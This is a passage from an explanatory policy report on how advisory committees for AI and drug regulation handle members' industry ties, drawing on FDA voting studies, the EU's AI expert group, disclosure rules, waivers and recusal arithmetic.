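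Influence on binding rules is harder to find. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy together opposed strict obligations for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. This suited Mistral, which had been lobbying against such obligations. Mensch, its chief executive, met ministers at Bilderberg, but this doesn't explain the governments' position, because he first appears on a Bilderberg list in 2024, after negotiators had agreed on the act. Mistral had influence because it was France's most promising AI company and had a former French minister for digital affairs among its advisers. The final act still included obligations for general-purpose models.

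Zuckerberg, Sacks and Musk, who spoke to Trump before he postponed his executive order on AI, do not appear on any of the four lists. A company with direct access to a president does not need a forum, and the executives at the G7 lunch in June did not need one either, because they could put their proposals to heads of government in person.

Forums may have mattered more when such access was rarer. *Informal Alliance* (2018), the historian Thomas Gijswijt's study of Bilderberg's first years, draws on archives on both sides of the Atlantic. It found that the meetings helped politicians, officials and businessmen from Western Europe and the United States build trust and work through disagreements about their alliance. The participants had a common enemy, and many already wanted closer cooperation.

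The guests who discuss AI at Bilderberg today have less in common than those of the 1950s did. European and American officials disagree about how strictly to regulate it, and the companies compete with one another. A weekend of conversation is therefore less likely to produce a common policy, although it could still help two officials settle a smaller matter. Bilderberg's influence in the 1950s is poor evidence for or against its influence on AI.

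### Records that would settle it

Guests can influence policy without votes or resolutions, because a minister can change their mind at a forum and not tell anyone why. The organisers say that guests attend as individuals rather than in an official capacity, which may make the talks franker but also gives governments an excuse to keep no notes. However, the guest lists identify ministers by their offices, and ministers still hold the powers of those offices when they return to work.

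The European Parliament's *Is the participation of three commissioners in the 2023 Bilderberg Meeting compatible with democracy?* (2023), a written question to the European Commission, asked why the three had gone, what their mission was and how the discussions would affect EU politics. The last part is the most important and the hardest to answer honestly, since people often don't know where they got an idea.

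Documents would be more reliable than memories. The most useful would be the briefing that officials wrote for a minister before a meeting, any note the minister wrote afterwards, and dated drafts of the policy from before and after. Under the Chatham House Rule, a minister can still write down an argument without saying who made it. If a clause changed soon after a meeting, and the new wording matched an argument in the minister's note, a researcher would have a serious case that the meeting influenced the policy.

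The researcher would still have to rule out other channels of influence. A company whose chief executive attends Bilderberg usually also employs lobbyists, answers public consultations and meets officials in their offices. Lobbying registers, published consultation responses and ministers' diaries would show whether the same argument had already reached the government. If only one of several officials working on the same rule attended, the researcher could also check whether that official's position changed while the others' did not.

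Some of these papers eventually become public. The website that copied the 2025 guest list also has thousands of pages of Bilderberg's internal correspondence and meeting reports, and historians such as Gijswijt have studied the early meetings in detail. At that pace, it would be several decades before the public learned what Kratsios and Hassabis heard in Washington. A government could shorten the wait by requiring any minister or senior official who attends a private forum to file a note on their discussions of pending policy, without naming the speakers.

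## Do members' ties change the advice, and can untied experts be found?

Members' ties are easier to study at drug regulators than at Bilderberg. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve particular drugs. Members declare their financial interests before each meeting and often vote in public, so researchers can compare the votes of members with and without ties to a company.

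### Votes on new drugs

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 FDA committees from 2001 to 2004. It counted any interest a member declared as a tie, such as shares, consulting fees or a research grant. At least one voting participant had a tie at 73 percent of meetings, but members rarely had to withdraw.

Lurie and colleagues were able to analyse yes-or-no votes on a drug from 76 meetings. People with a tie to the drug's maker or a competitor were about 10 percent more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug. When the researchers excluded the votes of everyone with a tie, the result became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and no different at four, but the winning side never changed.

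The recount makes the ties look more important than they were. Many of the votes were unanimous, and removing three people from a 10–0 vote shrinks the margin even if they voted as everyone else did. But ties that make little difference on average can still decide a close vote. Lurie and colleagues also describe a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, which was outside their sample. People who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 percent of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56 percent among the rest. Without them, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

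*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It distinguished members with ties only to the sponsor (the company seeking approval) from members who also had ties to its competitors.

| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, relative to members with no ties |
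|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 |

Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so the last figure does not mean that these members were five times as likely to vote yes. The New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) gives the probabilities. Members overall voted for the sponsor 52 percent of the time, those tied only to the sponsor 63 percent, and those who sat only on the sponsor's advisory board 84 percent.

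These figures help explain why Lurie and colleagues found no reversals. On average, 13 percent of a committee's members had a financial interest, or fewer than two people on a committee of 13. If two members each become 11 percentage points more likely to vote yes, the sponsor gains about a fifth of a vote. The sponsor would gain more on a committee where half the members had such ties.

### Why one tie can matter more than several

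A member paid by two competing companies may help one and hurt the other by voting for a drug. A member with several clients also risks less by displeasing one of them. Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) reports that members who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties.

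The opinion may also have come before the tie, because a company will tend to invite doctors who already like its drug onto its advisory board. The doctors whom every company wants may simply be the leading experts. It is impossible to tell from voting records which explanation is right, but under any of them an official choosing a committee has reason to be wary of a member with an exclusive tie. "Not all ties are alike," Pham-Kanter told Relias Media, warning that judging members by a simple count of their ties would exclude some good ones along with the bad.

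Her reassuring result about multiple ties may not apply to AI. Two rival developers have opposite interests when a government chooses between their models, but the same interest when it decides whether every developer must pay for outside testing. A member with ties to both would not be neutral on the second question, which is closer to what most AI committees discuss. Lurie and colleagues found a hint of this problem in medicine, where members tied to a drug's competitors were more likely to vote for the drug. One of their explanations was that a tie to any company might indicate a favourable attitude to the industry.

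Later research has made the picture less clear. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak link between ties and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but the link reversed under a broader definition. They also found that after a law in effect kept tied experts off the committees, members' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose, which reformers had not intended. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and judged the evidence on members' votes to be mixed. The evidence was much stronger for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of testifying in a drug's favour.

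Giving seats to affected groups does not avoid the problem of industry ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 FDA meetings from 2013 to 2022. (Kanter earlier published as Pham-Kanter.) At 38 percent of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group partly funded by drug companies, and at 11 percent the donors included the sponsor of the drug under review. The study did not test whether these representatives voted differently.

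### The European Union's expert group

No AI committee has comparable voting records. The best-documented dispute concerns the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory council that the European Commission set up in 2018 to write ethics guidelines and recommend policy. In slides for the European Parliament, *AI at the service of society* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who was a member, counted 52 experts: 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 26 from industry, half the group, because they included lobbying associations. They noted that the software company SAP had three links to the group, through an employee, a trade association and the chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

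Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their proposed bans included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens and AI systems that hide what they are. According to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), Ala-Pietilä then told Metzinger to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Metzinger said that industry representatives had threatened to leave if the word stayed. The April 2019 guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead.

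In an article excerpted by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud", but also the best in the world on the subject. He accused companies of "ethics washing", or holding ethical debates to delay binding laws. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association DigitalEurope, had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had worked with Metzinger on some of the text, shared his disappointment (Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*).

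Others defended the group. Bonefeld-Dahl would not comment on the red lines, but in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019) she praised "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group". Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, wrote that the group needed companies of different sizes and sectors because its work went well beyond ethics (Breton, 2022). Two academic members, Luciano Floridi and Andrea Renda, told EUobserver that money from technology companies had not affected their work. Floridi's laboratory at Oxford had funding from Google and Microsoft, and Renda held a chair that Google paid for. None of these replies addresses the reported threat to walk out.

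Members' ties were a poor guide to which side they took. Bergmann worked for a company and helped draft the red lines. Access Now, which pushed for them, also received money from technology companies. Industry members were not the only ones who threatened to leave. According to Klöver and Fanta, Floridi and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum said they would withdraw unless the group removed a section on long-term risks, such as machines that escape human control, and the section was reduced to a footnote. Dignum was still making a similar argument in 2026, when she and her colleagues criticised the UN panel's emphasis on catastrophic risk, so her position in 2019 was probably sincere.

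The same group returned to the red lines in June 2019, when it recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals and asked for talks to define red lines (ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*). Fanny Hidvegi, Access Now's representative in the group, still found the report vague on red lines and enforcement (Access Now's *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts*). The EU's 2024 AI Act prohibited several uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring. The companies' resistance may therefore have weakened one document without determining the law.

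The episode is good evidence that members can get their way without a majority. If organisers want every member's name on a text, anyone prepared to leave has something close to a veto, and a large company's departure would attract more attention than a philosopher's. The episode is much weaker evidence about what a different group would have written, because the main witness lost the argument and there was no second group with fewer company members to compare. The Commission also refused to release the experts' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data. Successive drafts with each member's comments would show who asked for which deletion.

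### Do diverse groups decide better?

Bonefeld-Dahl thought the EU group's diversity was its strength, while Pachl thought the group was not diverse enough. Both assumed that a mixed group gives better advice. Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004) contains the best-known mathematical argument for that view. Hélène Landemore, the political theorist who wants a global citizens' assembly on AI, drew on this argument in *Democratic Reason* (2013).

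Hong and Page imagined people searching a set of possible solutions, one of which is the best. From any starting point, each person either reaches a better solution or gets stuck. A group works like a relay team, with one member starting from wherever another got stuck, and stops when nobody can improve the result. The theorem rests on these assumptions about the people in the pool:

- Nobody can reach the best solution from every starting point.
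- For every solution except the best, somebody in the pool can improve on it.
- One type of person does better on average than every other type.

Given these assumptions, a sufficiently large group drawn at random will outperform an equally large group of the best individuals, provided the best come from a big enough crowd. Suppose there are four solutions, worth 1 to 4 points, and equal numbers of two types of people:

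| Starting solution | Type A reaches | Type B reaches | A and B together reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.75 | 2.75 | 4 |

The three best individuals in a large crowd will all be As. They all get stuck at solution 3, so together they average 3.75, no better than one of them alone. Three people drawn at random will include both types three times out of four, and average 3.81. Two people drawn at random are more often the same type and average only 3.63, so a random group must be large enough to beat the three best individuals.

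In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked the argument. She considered the theorem trivial because its assumptions guarantee that somebody in the pool can always make the next improvement. A large enough random group therefore cannot fail, while the group of "best" people is one person copied many times. She also showed that the published theorem was false without a further assumption. In Hong and Page's computer simulation, ten random problem-solvers beat the ten best by about two points out of 100, but Thompson thought this showed the value of randomness rather than diversity.

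The philosopher Daniel Singer answered the last point in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), using further simulations to argue that random groups did well because they were diverse. But in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found that groups of the best individuals could win when the problems were more regular, because expertise then carried over from one problem to another. In the original simulation, the values of neighbouring solutions were unrelated, so being good at one problem helped little with the next.

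AI committees face both kinds of problem. Someone who has tested many models for dangerous abilities will probably be good at testing the next one, so a committee on testing should not pass over specialists for the sake of variety. AI's effects on schools or elections are less regular, and people with different training may notice different mistakes in predictions about them.

The theorem also requires everyone to agree on which solutions are better, and members of the EU group did not. A Zalando engineer and a consumer advocate can correct each other's errors if both want an accurate estimate of how often face recognition fails, but improving on each other's answers will not settle whether the police should use it. The theorem requires members to get stuck in different places, not to differ in nationality or sex. A group of 40 people from 40 countries might all get stuck in the same places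 if they had trained in similar laboratories.

### Finding experts without ties

The FDA paid consultants to find out whether it could fill its committees with experts who had no financial ties. *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007) scored 124 members on their experience, publications and citations. The 32 members who had needed a waiver, which is permission to take part despite a financial interest, averaged 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rest averaged 0.31, which suggests that drug companies and the FDA were looking for the same people.

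The consultants then looked for replacements for 17 of the members with waivers. They found 70 candidates, whose average score, 0.54, was higher than that of the members they would replace. Thirty of the 70 had stated in published articles that they had no financial conflicts, enough to fill the vacancies in every field except pharmacology.

However, when FDA staff ran the same search on the 17 members, all of whom had known ties, it found no ties for three of them. If the search was wrong as often about the candidates, eight or nine of the 30 had ties, which leaves about 21 without. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 members. Nobody asked the candidates whether they were willing to serve. Ackerley and colleagues concluded that the FDA's ability to form panels without conflicts was "speculative" and that the screening would be slow and expensive. Lurie and colleagues were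 more hopeful, because seven of the 16 committees they studied had kept the rate of conflicts at or below 20 percent.

The FDA has since needed few waivers on some committees. The US Congress's auditor found that the FDA's 496 invitations to 17 meetings of its opioid committees between 2018 and 2025 led to 15 recusals and one waiver (GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026)). The FDA's cancer committee received 24 waivers over roughly the same period, so the supply of untied experts evidently differs by field.

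### How each definition shrinks the pool in AI

Industry employs a larger share of AI experts than it used to. According to Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), about 21 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2004 and nearly 70 percent in 2020. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* put the 2022 figure for the United States and Canada at 71 percent, with 20 percent going to universities.

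A ban on current employees still leaves enough experts to fill a committee. The EU found 60 for its AI Scientific Panel under such a ban. The European Commission also provided for a reserve list of suitable applicants to replace any member who resigned or lost their independence.

Counting research funding as a tie rules out many more people. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla looked at computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of those whose funding they could trace, just over half had received money directly from large technology companies. When they also counted past jobs and funding received as students, it was more than four in five. The figures are old and cover only four prominent universities, which probably attract more corporate money than most. Mohamed Abdalla told EUobserver that money does not necessarily change anyone's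 view, but that critics of the companies are less likely to apply for it.

Together, these figures give a rough idea of how quickly the pool shrinks. Of 100 new AI PhDs, about 20 go to universities. If half of those 20 take company money, ten are left, but if four in five of the 20 have some past or present tie, only four are left. Even so, 4 percent of the UN panel's 2,600 applicants would be 104 people, enough to fill a committee. Covering every specialism and region with those 104 would be harder.

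A ban on experts funded by foundations would exclude many researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI but few in most other fields, while a ban on those funded by companies would fall more heavily on researchers who need large amounts of computing power. Some donors also have a stake in the industry. The Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn, for example, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and has financed a good deal of research on AI risk, though this is not evidence that he has influenced anyone's findings.

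Shareholdings are the easiest tie to measure, but a complete ban would make no sense, because anyone whose pension tracks the American stock market owns a little of Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. The FDA judges holdings by size. Its one waiver for the opioid committees went to a member with $25,000 to $50,000 in two competing companies, which was less than 5 percent of the member's investments outside property. Shares in a private AI company are more troubling, because the owner may be unable to sell them quickly and they may make up most of the owner's wealth.

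Former employment is the hardest tie to interpret. Many people who leave AI companies keep their shares, and some hope to go back. Others leave because they object to what the company is doing. When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected that refusing would lose him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares. A rule against former employees would exclude him along with someone who left on good terms and still owned a large stake.

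### What former insiders know

People who have worked on the most advanced models know things that companies don't publish, such as which safety tests the staff take seriously and how a model can be made to look safer than it is. But this knowledge goes out of date quickly. Somebody who left a company three years ago may know little about its current models. People who left last month know a great deal, but they probably still have shares and close friends there. A long waiting period therefore excludes former staff when they would be most useful.

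Other fields have managed without insiders on the committee itself. In *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice*, Gottstein and Matz (2007) discuss nuclear weapons, where virtually all the experts work for governments. They wanted academies to form committees of independent scientists who knew enough to understand and criticise the official experts' work. A physicist who has never built a warhead can still find a mistake in a calculation about one. But the physicist has to see the calculation, and outside AI researchers often cannot see the equivalent work in their field.

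Governments can also hire former insiders as full-time staff, who no longer depend on a company for their salary. Britain's AI Security Institute did this in 2024 when it recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to direct its research. A committee with such staff would lose much less by excluding insiders from membership.

How much a committee loses by excluding experts with ties also depends on its subject. A panel on AI and employment needs economists, employers and workers more than it needs people who have trained large models. A panel judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon would lose far more, because so few people have tested models for that risk.

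## Which rules suit which kind of committee?

The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the EU, can hear from experts whose company ties would normally exclude them. Under its policy (European Medicines Agency, 2024), such a person can testify as an "expert witness" while the drug company's representatives are in the room, but takes no part in the members' discussion or conclusions.

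Committees have many other tools for choosing members and managing those members' ties. Each tool prevents a particular problem and can fail in its own way, so the right combination depends on whether a committee assesses, advises or decides.

### Finding and choosing members

An open call keeps officials from choosing only among people they already know. It fails if officials settle on names beforehand, or if few people can afford to do the work unpaid. Gottstein and Matz suggested that officials appoint only people nominated by leading research institutions. That takes the first choice away from officials, but gives it to institutions whose leaders may all know one another.

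The World Health Organization (WHO) adds a period of public comment. After an open call, WHO's *Public notice of proposed second term members of Scientific Advisory Group* (2026) named 24 proposed members of a group that studies the origins of new pathogens, and gave the public two weeks to comment before WHO appointed anyone. Someone who knows of an undeclared consultancy can then report it before the appointment. With a similar comment period, the campaign groups that objected to Jim Snabe's appointment as EU envoy could have raised his unmentioned board seats before he started work. But organised campaigners can also use the two weeks to attack a scientist whose findings they dislike.

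Published criteria make it harder for officials to invent reasons for their choices afterwards, but only if the criteria are specific enough to rule somebody out. The EU's AI Act requires members of its Advisory Forum to have "recognised expertise in the field of AI", which excludes few applicants. The rules for its Scientific Panel are tighter. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least one and at most three experts from each EU country and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if enough qualified people apply. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from those countries. Judging by the nationalities the Commission lists, 11 of the 60 members come from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum.

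Limits on seats per sector stop one side from outvoting the rest. The AI Act requires the Advisory Forum to balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, among its commercial members, to balance small firms and others. But it sets no numbers, so the Commission could give non-profits 36 of the 174 seats and still call the forum balanced. The balance matters because the Commission must consult the forum when it prepares requests for technical standards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). A numerical limit would be easier to enforce, though officials could evade it by counting a retired executive or a company-funded institute as non-industry.

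### "Fairly balanced" committees in American law

The US Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, partly because it feared that businesses were using advisory committees to steer government agencies in private. The Act covers most groups of outsiders that advise the President or an agency. Each group must have a charter, announce its meetings, normally hold them in public, and let people inspect its minutes and papers. Its membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions. The agency must also prevent special interests and the official who appoints the members from improperly influencing the advice.

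The reference to functions gives a lot of control to whoever writes the charter. In 1983, a federal appeals court allowed President Reagan's commission on government costs to consist largely of business executives, because its job was to apply business methods to government. Groups defending food programmes for the poor had argued that people who depended on those programmes should be represented.

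Courts have also disagreed about whether they can judge a committee's balance. In 1989, consumer groups challenged a committee on bacteria in food and lost, with each of the three appeal judges writing a separate opinion. One thought the law gave courts no usable standard, another thought the committee was balanced enough, and the third would have ruled for the groups. In 1999, the federal appeals court whose circuit includes Texas and Louisiana was willing to review a committee's balance, but the appeals court for the western states refused to do so in 2008.

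Challengers sometimes win. In 2020, a federal judge in Washington ruled that a presidential commission on policing had broken the Act because its members all came from law enforcement. He later required its report to carry a notice of the violation. The case suggests that a committee drawn from one profession can violate the Act, but courts would probably be slower to rule against one that was merely lopsided.

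Two American technology committees show how much room this leaves. According to Government Technology's *Who Serves on the New National AI Advisory Committee?*, the Commerce Department asked the public to nominate members for that committee, and the 27 it announced in 2022 included 12 from companies, seven academics and a representative of the AFL-CIO, the main union federation. Executives and investors got 12 of the first 13 places on the President's science council (PCAST) in 2026. A government lawyer could defend even that membership by arguing that the council's function is to advise on American leadership in technology.

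The Act has done more to open committees' records than to change their membership. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to recommend how the United States should use AI for defence and security. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The commission did most of its early work in private, and in 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued to see its records and attend its meetings.

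Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that December that the commission was a government agency and so had to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. McFadden disagreed in June 2020, so the commission also had to open its meetings and publish its papers. By then it had sent Congress an interim report and a first set of recommendations. EPIC won access to the later work but had not asked the court to change who sat on the commission.

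### What members declare, and who sees it

Disclosure helps a committee find conflicts of interest before they affect its work. International bodies disagree about how widely to share what members declare.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps its conflict-of-interest forms confidential. Under its policy (IPCC, 2024), authors declare their jobs, consulting work, research support, investments and relevant unpaid roles. The leaders of each working group check the authors' forms. A conflicts committee of the IPCC's own elected leaders and two legal experts from UN bodies checks candidates for senior posts and takes the hardest cases. The secretariat destroys the forms five years after the assessment ends.

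The secrecy probably makes volunteers more willing to disclose. An IPCC task group thought that the rules international organisations apply to salaried staff might deter volunteer scientists. But outsiders have to trust the IPCC's leaders to judge their colleagues fairly. The one useful exception is that when the committee keeps an author despite a conflict that cannot be resolved, because nobody else could make the same contribution, it must publish the conflict and its reasons.

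The IPCC also distinguishes a conflict of interest from bias, by which it means a strongly held point of view. Someone who could gain directly from a report has a conflict of interest and may have to sell an investment or withdraw. Believing that a risk is serious is only a bias, which the IPCC handles by choosing authors who disagree with one another. Critics of elite networks could use the same distinction, since they mostly object to a shared outlook.

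WHO shares declarations more widely. Its *Code of Conduct* requires members to tell one another about their interests at the outset, unless the chair or secretariat does it for them, so colleagues can allow for a member's ties during the discussion. The public may learn less, because WHO's manual lets the Director-General decide whether a publication includes the interests of the experts who contributed to it. Experts must submit their declaration forms at least two weeks before a meeting, and preferably four (WHO, 2020). In 2014, WHO lowered the threshold for a significant financial interest from $10,000 to $5,000 (WHO, 2014).

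The European Medicines Agency publishes the declaration and CV of each of its experts, who numbered 5,276 at the end of 2025. The agency's *2025* (2026) shows how much checking such a system needs. Staff found errors in the forms of 46 of the 934 experts who joined that year. Fifteen of those 46 had left out recent company work that was listed on their CVs. In a later check of 225 serving members, staff made 23 findings, mostly mismatches between documents, but no conflicted expert had taken part in a matter they should have avoided.

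The agency separately investigated two experts who had failed to declare ties incompatible with their work. One gave up a financial interest, and the other stopped working for the agency and kept a consultancy. The agency concluded that neither had deliberately hidden the tie. Public declarations also help because a former colleague or journalist may notice an interest that is missing from both the form and the CV, which comparing the two would not reveal.

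Too much disclosure can make the important ties harder to see. In 2025, the agency began counting a post at a university or hospital as an indirect interest, and the number of experts with indirect interests rose from 403 to 971. Very few of the newly declared posts led to any restriction.

Disclosure can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 if their incentive was secret and $24 if they had to disclose it. The guessers discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough to offset the exaggeration. The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once they had given a warning. Scientists with reputations to protect may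 behave differently, but a committee should not rely on published disclosures alone.

The EU's AI Scientific Panel follows the public model. The Commission publishes members' declarations, which cover the relevant circumstances of close family, along with short biographies. Tucker and colleagues want the UN's scientific panel to publish declarations too, and to have a standing conflicts committee with rules on recusal. This would combine the medicines agency's openness with a committee like the IPCC's. The committee would need some members from outside the panel to avoid repeating the IPCC's weakness.

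### Bans and waiting periods

A ban on shareholdings removes the temptation to protect an investment. The European Medicines Agency excludes anyone who owns shares in a drug company, works for one or advises one on general strategy, but allows members to hold diversified funds that someone else manages. When it tightened its rules in 2025, only four committee or group members had ties that the new rules forbade, and all four gave them up. EFPIA, the drug industry's federation, had warned that a strict reading could worsen a shortage of experts (Citeline's *EMA's Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts*). The federation has an interest in who sits on these committees, but its warning applies more strongly to AI, where fewer experts work in the public sector.

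The AI Scientific Panel's ban covers employees and contractors of AI providers but does not name shareholders. A member who owned OpenAI stock would have to declare it, and the secretariat would then decide what to do. A ban on shareholding like the medicines agency's would be safer, because the panel can issue alerts that lead the AI Office to investigate a company.

The existing ban is also not entirely clear. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, the Act defines a provider as any body, including a public authority, that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name. Read literally, this could include a university that runs its own chatbot, and so its professors. The Commission can avoid excluding them because the ban applies to ties that "could affect" an expert's independence, but it then has to judge which ties could.

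Waiting periods deal with loyalty to a former employer. For three years after leaving a drug company, a member of a European Medicines Agency committee may not work on that company's products or chair the committee. The AI Scientific Panel has no waiting period. One of its members, Miles Brundage, left OpenAI in October 2024, saying he wanted more independence. Under the medicines agency's rules, he would have to stay out of matters concerning OpenAI until October 2027, though his old job is not evidence of bias. The same rules would waste more expertise in AI, because insiders' knowledge goes out of date so quickly. A one-year period would waste less, and could apply only to matters involving the former employer.

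A member may also go easy on a company that might hire them. The medicines agency requires members to report any plan to join a company, even if they have not signed a contract, and then bars them from all agency work. Two people reported such plans in 2025. The rule takes few resources and suits any committee, but it depends on members reporting plans that nobody else may know about.

Officials can misuse bans to remove critics. In 2017, the US Environmental Protection Agency barred scientists who held its research grants from its advisory committees, but not scientists who worked for the companies it regulated. A federal appeals court rejected the policy in 2020 because the agency had not justified its departure from the existing ethics rules. A government could do the same to an AI committee by banning people with foundation grants while admitting those with company contracts.

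### Ethics waivers and David Sacks

American law makes it a crime for federal officials to take part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, unless they have a written waiver or an exemption. Most officials can get a waiver only if whoever appointed them finds that the interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. The test is looser for many outside members of advisory committees, who can get a waiver if the government's need for their services outweighs the potential conflict.

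David Sacks received two waivers in 2025, while he was the White House's AI and crypto czar. He held the post part-time and stayed at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. The first, in March, allowed him to work on cryptocurrency policy after he and the firm had sold more than $200 million of related holdings, including at least $85 million of his own. The second allowed him to work on AI while keeping some of his technology investments. The New York Times reported that November that he still had stakes, directly or through Craft, in at least 449 companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest.

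The waivers made his participation lawful, so his investments are not evidence of misconduct, but the case raises doubts about how waivers work. The White House lawyer who approves a waiver works for the President who chose the adviser. And if officials compare a stake with the person's total wealth, as the US Food and Drug Administration did for a member of its opioid committees, a billionaire can keep a stake that would count as very large for anyone else. An independent ethics office could decide instead, and publish its reasons before the adviser starts work.

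Officials can avoid needing a waiver by calling a member an industry representative instead of an independent expert, because the law on financial conflicts does not cover representatives. Congress's auditor found in 2004 that some agencies had used this label for people they had appointed for their expertise. A committee's membership list should therefore show whether each member is a representative or an independent expert.

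### When too many members have to withdraw

When members with ties to a company recuse themselves from matters involving it, the committee can still use their help on everything else. Recusal becomes a problem when several members have ties to the same company.

Suppose a regulator has nine members and at least five must take part in a decision. If five of the nine have ties to the company before it, recusal leaves four, and the regulator cannot act. The company may then continue as before. The effect of smaller numbers of recusals depends on the voting rule:

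| Members recused | Members left | Votes needed if any action requires five in favour | Votes needed if a majority of those taking part is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | No decision possible | No decision possible |

If a nine-member committee always needs five votes to act, each recusal works like a vote against. After four recusals, the remaining five members have to be unanimous. If a simple majority of the remaining members is enough, three people can make a binding decision for the whole committee.

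Whoever appoints the members therefore has to limit in advance how many have ties to the same company. The limit can be no higher than four of the nine, and a limit of two would leave room for a vacancy and an illness. Vacancies alone can stop a regulator. The US Federal Election Commission had too few members to make most decisions for much of the period between September 2019 and December 2020.

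A limit on how many members can have ties to each company does not help with decisions that affect the whole industry. If each of the nine members had a tie to a different AI developer, only one would have to withdraw from a case about one of those developers, but all nine would have an interest in a rule that covered every developer. Only a ban on current ties to any developer would prevent this. A company could also try to force a recusal, for example by hiring a member's spouse just before a case. Appointing alternates in advance would make that tactic less useful.

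Recusal works less well on a scientific assessment panel, where members influence the outcome mostly through drafting. A member with a conflict of interest who sits out a vote may already have changed the text in many small ways, so the panel should keep that member off the relevant chapter from the start.

### Terms, minutes and removal

Fixed terms stop members from staying after their knowledge is out of date. They can also make members cautious, because someone who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Members of the AI Scientific Panel, who advise the Commission's AI Office, serve two-year terms that the Commission can renew. A longer, non-renewable term suits a regulator better. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board, for example, serve a single eight-year term. If terms end in different years, no single government can easily replace all the members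 at once.

Published minutes help outsiders check whether a committee follows its own rules. The European Medicines Agency's minutes record which members had restrictions and on which subjects. Publishing full transcripts can discourage dissent, though. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), found that members then became less likely to voice disagreement. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) also found more conformity after the change, but thought that better preparation by less experienced members outweighed it.

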